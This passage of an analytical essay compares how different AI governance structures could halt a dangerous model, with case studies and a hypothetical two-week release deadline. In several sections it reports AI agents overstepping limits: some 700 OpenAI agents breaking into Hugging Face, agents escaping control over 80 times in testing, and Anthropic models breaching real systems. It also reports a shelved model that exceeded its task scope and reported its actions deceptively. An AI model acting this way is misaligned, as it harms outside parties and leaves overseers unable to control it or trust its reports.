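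A hedge fund could sue the directors for neglecting its returns by shelving a model, and an employee worried about safety could sue them for neglecting the mission by releasing it. Both would probably lose, because the duty is so easy to meet. But most people with $2 million of Anthropic stock bought it or kept it to make money, so directors have more reason to expect lawsuits over returns than over the mission.

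In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors only that the usual balancing duty applies and that the Trust should help the company carry it out "responsibly". It doesn't promise to put the mission before profit. According to Mowshowitz, the document plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This may have reassured investors, but they could also quote it if the directors later made an expensive decision for the sake of safety.

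Of the existing arrangements, OpenAI's gives directors the best defense against lawsuits, because the attorneys general require them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. That defense comes more from the attorneys general than from the Foundation that appoints the directors.

### Competition

A company that pauses alone bears the full commercial loss but removes only part of the danger. If four companies are about to release similar models, and each release has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 7.8%. If one company pauses, that chance falls to about 5.9%, and the other three may take its customers.

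Anthropic makes a similar argument. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote an essay calling on AI companies to "pace" the development of their most advanced models. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't do most of what the essay proposes unless the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which the protesters outside its headquarters wanted banned.

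On the day of the listing, Amodei made a stronger promise in remarks quoted by NPR. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would stop when it knew a model was dangerous, but would not slow down in general while others continued. The difficult cases are those where test results are ambiguous and a rival is about to release a similar model.

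In November, Sam Altman called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and a bad thing. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries about open Chinese models that will answer almost any question. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, she asks whether American companies will reconsider some safeguards as that competition grows.

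Trustees have no special protection against this pressure, because it doesn't depend on money. A trustee who owns no stock and cares only about humanity may still think that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. Trustees find this argument hard to reject even when it is wrong, because it is sometimes right.

A government is best placed to resist competitive pressure because it can make every company in its territory stop at once. But it does this by regulating companies, not by appointing their directors, and it may be as reluctant to fall behind another country as a company is to fall behind a rival.

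### How investors and scholars judged the listing

Before the listing, analysts were unsure whether investors would accept Anthropic's structure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public benefit status. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0, but thought the prospectus could change the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on whether the Amodeis got control through special shares and what happened to the Trust.

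Investors then bought the stock in a record offering, although, according to the Associated Press story, shareholders generally dislike this kind of structure because it gives the board more power than it gives them. Any discount investors may have demanded because of the Trust was too small to keep the offering from setting a record.

Investors may also see safety as good for business. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats an AI system that goes wrong as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust. Investors who think this way would support delaying a model that might embarrass the company next year, but they have less reason to support a delay when the harm would fall mostly on other people.

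Scholars were more doubtful. In an interview with Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Tallarita discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. His later comments to NPR suggest that he doesn't think the Trust is enough by itself. Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, saw a clearer advantage in the company's legal form. He said that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, even if they thought him the wrong owner, and that public benefit status is meant to avoid that situation.

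Some safety researchers have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and wants companies to compete on safety.

The strong demand for the shares gives little reassurance about safety. Investors would have offered much less than $83 a share if they had expected the trustees' directors to shelve profitable models often. Many investors probably expect the Trust to cost them very little, because they think either that Anthropic's models will be safe or that the trustees will rarely interfere.

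## How each structure would stop a dangerous model

A catastrophic-risk decision is a decision to halt, delay or restrict an AI system because it might cause very large harm. To make one, a company needs five things. Somebody with power has to hear about the danger early. The people deciding have to understand the evidence, have the legal authority to stop the model, act quickly enough to use it before the release, and be willing to accept the losses from doing so.

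Who appoints the directors mostly affects whether they have the legal authority to stop a model and are willing to accept the losses from doing so. How early they learn of a danger depends more on the company's internal procedures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Directors who received these documents could learn of a danger well before anyone set a release date. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

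### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said it would offer the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The trustees reportedly encouraged this, but their directors could not have forced it, because they held only three of the board's seven seats until April 14, a week after the announcement. The Trust then gained a majority, but had lost it by June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Fortune, 2026).

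Management seems to have made both decisions. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided on releases and told the board and the trustees before going ahead. The Mythos decision is decent evidence that the trustees heard about a danger early. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive, evidently agreed with them, so the decision doesn't show that they could stop a release he wanted.

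Anthropic may not have given up much by restricting the model, either. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that Anthropic had little to lose while its model outperformed its competitors', and that the caution had elements of a publicity stunt. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, which came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing. But those weeks gave defenders time to fix software before attackers got similar tools, so the restriction could have been useful even if it was also good marketing.

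### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, but on September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the authorized scope of a task, and the other how it reported what it had done.

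This is better evidence than Mythos of willingness to accept a loss, since OpenAI's customers never got the model in any form. But they had plenty of other models to use. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost a month or two of having a somewhat better product.

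Management again appears to have made the decision. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could have ordered the same thing, and managers who know that may prefer to act first. But OpenAI was also under investigation over the break-in at Hugging Face, so it had another reason to be careful that month.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's directors could not have stopped the July 2026 attack while it was happening, because the company didn't know about it. About 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

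OpenAI responded fairly quickly. In July it told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee." Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for new monitoring at about 20%.

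Management accepted those costs without anyone replacing a director. But the pause coincided with preparations for a more powerful model. On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI released Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

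How a company explains an incident also affects whom its directors hold responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from the managers who designed the test environment. The warning applies to boards too. Directors who treat an incident as a model's misbehavior will ask for better training methods, but they should also ask who approved the test and who was watching it.

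After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios. An appointer who wants to prevent this kind of harm needs directors who oversee testing as well as releases.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued both OpenAI and the Foundation that appoints its directors on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

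According to Xinhua, one allegation is that OpenAI told Bonta's investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the Foundation's committee knew about all of them, its members have to explain why they allowed the testing to continue. If it didn't, its access to the company's information is worse than the 2025 agreement with California suggests.

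An OpenAI spokesperson said that Bonta was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Bonta relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it surrender profits from the alleged violations. These remedies would not change the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

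He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. Another way of counting, such as by the number of customers the company misled, could produce a much larger sum. A court order to stop certain tests would probably matter more to the directors than either sum.

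The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI announced the break-in. A government that learns of a danger from a press release will usually be too late to prevent the first harm, but it may prevent the next one.

### Decisions at Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In June 2023, founder-controlled Meta withheld Voicebox, a finished model that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta published the research but not the model or its code, because people might misuse them. Nobody had to persuade a trustee or win a vote to withhold it. But Voicebox was a research project that earned no revenue, so the decision is weak evidence of what Mark Zuckerberg would do with a model that Meta's business depended on.

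Elon Musk's xAI restricted its Grok chatbot only after people had used it, around the start of 2026, to make sexualized images of real women and children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers, and about a week later said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. A founder can change a product quickly, but in this case most of the pressure to do so came from outside the company.

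Microsoft, whose shareholders have one vote per share, delayed an AI feature called Recall in 2024. Recall takes frequent pictures of a user's screen so that the user can search them later. Security researchers showed that an intruder could easily read the stored data, and on June 13, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft said it would test the feature with volunteers first. It began the general release in April 2025.

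Shareholders had no known part in Microsoft's decision to delay Recall. The company was already under pressure over its security, and its president testified to Congress about it on the same day. Recall threatened customers' privacy rather than their lives. Customers would have blamed Microsoft for any data theft, so the delay was probably also good for business.

### The safety committees in practice

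OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee originally included Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to review. After a 90-day study in 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management.

The committee works alongside an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses models and recommends safeguards before each release decision, as Stokel-Walker explains. The delays Kolter described in his testimony give the committee a track record. But it depends heavily on the company's staff for early information, and its relationship with them became strained in October 2026.

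That month OpenAI fired three safety employees, at least two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. They addressed the letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a statement.

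The reasons for the firings are still disputed. Mikita Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with board members, and Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the break-in. Directors need contacts like these to hear about a danger before management decides how to present it. If employees now think such conversations could get them fired, the committee will learn less, whatever legal powers it has.

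Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI still has a team to do the technical work of assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The three former employees want OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. This would help most if the evaluators could report directly to the committee. Management could still end an evaluator's contract, but doing so quietly would be harder.

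Anthropic's safety and risk committee is newer and has less of a public record. Its two members in October 2026, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, joined the board only that year. Either can block a motion by voting against it, though the other could still take a concern to the full board. A third member with a background in AI safety would prevent ties and add expertise that the committee lacks.

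Voluntary promises are unlikely to make these committees much stronger. The news summary *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and technology executives agreed in September 2026 on a framework that calls for controls, audits and board oversight. Elon Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework." Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

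The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety for its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got an A− for governance and accountability, OpenAI and xAI each got a C−, Google DeepMind got a D and Meta got a D−. Anthropic also came first overall in the December 2025 edition, with a C+.

The governance category covers a company's legal structure and mission, but much of it concerns whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is and how the company has treated employees who spoke up. Good whistleblowing practices help directors get information early, but they are weak evidence that four directors would vote to halt a profitable model.

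Outside graders can also miss changes in a company's structure. The press did not report that xAI had dropped its public benefit status until after the July 2025 edition, so the panel may have given the company credit for a commitment it no longer had. The July grades predate OpenAI's restructuring, and both editions predate Anthropic's listing. The grades are a reasonable guide to how open the companies were in 2025, but they are poor evidence of who could stop a model now.

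### A dangerous model and a two-week deadline

Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help someone with little training kill a very large number of people. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model before a rival launches a similar one in two weeks. The safety staff disagree. The delays below are estimates based on notice rules and how quickly boards have acted in the past.

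At Anthropic, staff would take the results to Narasimhan and Liddell, who would ask for a board meeting. If the three directors chosen by general shareholders backed the release, all four Trust directors would have to vote against it to stop it. If one of the Trust seats were still vacant, the vote could split three to three, and the motion to halt would fail. The process would take an estimated three to seven days.

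The trustees could try to replace a Trust director who sided with the chief executive. At least three of the five trustees would have to agree, and then find someone willing to join the board of a huge listed company and shelve its newest product within days. That would take an estimated one to three weeks. If the director held the seat that employees can protect, a staff vote could add several weeks. The trustees could improve their chances by keeping a list of people who had already agreed to serve at short notice.

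OpenAI's route is shorter because its committee can block a release without a vote of the company's board. If Paul Christiano has joined the four people who were on the committee in 2024, he and Kolter would need one more vote to order a halt, and the committee could act in an estimated one to four days.

The chief executive could argue that the committee's unpublished contract doesn't cover the release. The Foundation's board, most of whose members are also company directors, could presumably replace committee members too. The committee could probably still maintain a two-week halt, but it might not be able to maintain one for six months.

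At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling founder, nobody could reliably stop the release against his wishes. The directors could vote for a halt, but he has enough votes to replace them. Their best hope would be to change his mind, perhaps by threatening to resign together and explain why in public. If Zuckerberg wanted a halt, he could order one within hours and keep it in place for years.

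At Amazon, where each share has one vote, a majority of the directors could halt the model in an estimated three to ten days. No shareholder could dismiss them before the deadline, so their jobs would be safer in the short term than those of Meta's directors. But they would have to hear about the tests and then give up revenue to prevent harm that would mostly fall on other people. If they refused to act, shareholders could not replace them in time, because Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting and organizing a contest for board seats would take an estimated two to six months.

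Google DeepMind has some of the people best able to judge the danger, but its leaders could only recommend a halt. If Google's chief executive wanted the release, he could overrule them the same day. Alphabet's board could then overrule him by majority vote, in an estimated three to ten days. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, acting together, could replace that board, so the directors would want to know their views before voting.

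A government with a golden share could stop the model fastest, if its veto powers covered releases. One official could object in an estimated one to three days without having to win a vote. But the official would need to know about the tests, and might want the model released because the military could use it or because the rival was foreign. A single government director without a veto would lose six to one on a seven-member board, but could warn a regulator.

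Current law gives American officials less help. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is longer than this deadline, and a worrying test result would probably not count as one. A state could ask a court for an emergency order if an employee warned it in time. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but investigating and issuing the order would probably take weeks or months.

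The table shows how well each structure meets the five needs in this case. The ratings are judgments, and the times are the estimates given above.

| Structure | Early information | People able to judge it | Legal authority | Speed (estimated) | Willingness to bear the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (Anthropic) | Fair: trustees get regular briefings | Weak: few AI specialists | Strong with four loyal directors, weak with three | 3–7 days, or weeks if trustees must replace a director | Strong: trustees own no stock |
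| Nonprofit parent (OpenAI) | Fair: depends on staff speaking freely | Strong: Kolter and Christiano | Strong for releases, less clear for tests | 1–4 days | Mixed: the Foundation owns a large stake |
| Founder (Meta) | Strong: the founder runs the company | Depends on the founder's advisers | Complete for the founder, weak for directors | Hours if the founder agrees, otherwise never | None here: the founder wants the release |
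| Investors (Amazon) | Weak: directors rely on management | Mixed | Strong for directors, slow for shareholders | 3–10 days for directors, 2–6 months for shareholders | Weak when strangers bear the harm |
| Parent company (Google DeepMind) | Strong inside the laboratory | Strong | Complete for the parent, none for the laboratory | Hours for Google, 3–10 days for Alphabet's board | Weak: the parent wants to beat its rival |
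| Government (golden share) | Weak without a duty to report tests | Mixed | Strong only if the veto covers releases | 1–3 days | Uncertain: may want the model itself |

Most of these ratings would change if the chief executive wanted the halt. A founder would then be the best protection, and trustees would have little to do except support the decision. Management chose caution in the real decisions on Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, so both were closer to this case.

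Keeping a model off the market for months would be harder than missing the two-week deadline. Once the rival had launched, the chief executive could argue that the danger already existed and that the halt was only driving customers away. The directors would need an answer ready, such as evidence that their model was more dangerous than the rival's. They could also give their test results to the government and the rival on the first day, which might persuade the rival to wait.
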